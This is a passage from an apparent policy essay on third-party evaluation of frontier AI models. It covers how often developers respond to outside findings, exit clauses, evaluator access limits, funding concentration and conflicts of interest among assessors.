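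The share of findings without a real response could also be higher than reported, because a company may credit an outsider for a change it had already planned, or announce a fix that does not work. If this were true of 5 of the 25 credited responses, the share would rise to 89 percent. These errors could add at most 14 points, whereas quiet fixes could lower the figure by much more.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses "exit clauses", which let a developer stop an evaluator from publishing adverse findings. The public may then learn only that a review took place. If companies block the findings they least want to deal with, the published record makes them look more responsive than they are. Outsiders can't compare the number of blocked findings with the number of problems companies fixed before publication.

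The share of significant findings that developers did nothing about is probably below 86 percent, and perhaps well below. The Belfer Center team claims only to have found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify.

That is still a serious problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments "protect against blind spots". A company that believes this could list the significant findings it received and what it did about each, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

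Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. Even a rule that only required a written reply would help outsiders tell whether a company had fixed a problem, disputed it or never looked into it.

### What the count says about critiques of documents

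The forum post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* distinguishes outsiders who produce new facts, for instance by testing a model or trying to break into a company's systems, from those who analyse whether the available evidence supports the company's conclusion. People often confuse these two jobs. The Belfer Center study is mainly about the first, while most critics of frameworks and system cards do the second.

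The study's definition of a response works much better for jailbreaks than for complaints about vague thresholds, because a company can block a jailbreak with a filter but can only answer a complaint about wording by explaining or rewriting the text. OpenAI's corrected labelling of the o1 system card and Anthropic's clarification of its policy after readers' comments would not count as responses. The 86 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often companies ignore critiques of their documents.

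Developers could respond to critiques of their documents more or less often than to problems testers find in their models. Correcting a system card may take an afternoon, while changing a model can take months. But a company has an obvious interest in fixing an embarrassing jailbreak, and much less interest in replacing a vague promise with one a regulator could enforce. Critics of documents may therefore succeed more often than testers when they ask for small corrections, and less often when they ask for firmer commitments.

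The study does help readers interpret a developer's silence. If companies seldom credit outsiders even for finding a specific hazard, the lack of credit after a critique is weak evidence that nobody at the company read it. Outsiders can still detect changes to a document by comparing the new version with a saved copy of the old one. *Silent Revision* (2026) tries to measure undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks.

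### How much independent checking exists

Companies can respond only to problems that somebody finds, so the amount of outside testing matters. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation responsible for it. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal, an average of nearly five per card. About 166 had an outside evaluator, or roughly two per card.

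A count like this weights a short quiz and a month of expert testing equally, so it cannot show how much of the evidence came from outsiders. A low outside share is not necessarily bad. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* suggests that outsiders should probably produce only a small part of the facts in a risk analysis. That seems reasonable, because a company knows its own model best, but then it matters more that someone independent can check the company's work.

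Outside evaluators often cannot check developers' models well at present. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* adds that, as of early 2025, outsiders mostly tested models with the safeguards switched on, which can hide dangerous abilities.

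In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that most outside assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use. When developers share more, they usually negotiate each contract separately and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The researchers propose four levels of assurance for audits, place the best current practice at the first level, and consider the top two not yet feasible.

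Casper co-wrote both the Charnock and Brundage papers, which call for better outside access, so his study of company responses supports a position he already held. Several of Brundage's other co-authors work at organisations that might carry out the audits, such as METR and Apollo Research. Neither fact makes the evidence wrong, and people who negotiate for access are well placed to describe the limits of that access.

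The mapping also leaves out models that have no system card. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It could match published safety results to a specific model for only 31 of them, and just nine had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. Some of these models were probably too weak to pose serious risks, and the companies may have tested others privately. Still, the 75 cards probably give too favourable a picture of the industry.

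System cards alone make outside testing look rarer than it is, because a lot of it never appears in them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* reviews 248 outside sources and 186 release reports from developers on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. It describes the developers' own reporting as sparse and often superficial. Most of the outside checking relies on what the public can already see or use.

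### The same evaluators and the same funders

The outside evaluations in system cards are less varied than their number suggests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the same evaluators work with multiple developers, and that some receive money from companies they help evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports much of the work. The concentration was significantly greater than random allocation would produce, but some concentration is expected because few funders are interested in such a specialised field. The mapping covers only funding that organisations disclose.

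Evaluators who share a funder can make the same mistakes even if everyone acts in good faith. Open Philanthropy reported that the British and American government institutes both used tests it helped pay for, including LAB-Bench, when they examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. A flaw in LAB-Bench could have misled both institutes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that designed their own tests.

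Money from developers is a more direct concern. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists its clients, including OpenAI, which paid for work on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and Google DeepMind, for which Epoch did model evaluations in 2025. Epoch notes that it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. Also in 2025, Epoch published Ho and Berg's criticism of both companies' biology tests, so the payments did not prevent critical work. Readers cannot know whether such payments discourage other criticism, but they can be more careful where payments are disclosed.

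Developers continue to work with the same outside assessors. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including METR, which already had staff inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but thought the agreements fell short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Closer access should let METR and the others find more, but it does little to widen the range of assessors.

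Future counts of company responses could also become less informative if more testing moves inside companies and developers can block the results, because fewer adverse findings will reach the public record. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators keep editorial control and that developers have only narrow rights to redact. Large developers have accepted similar terms before. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared unpublished information and let METR publish without their approval.
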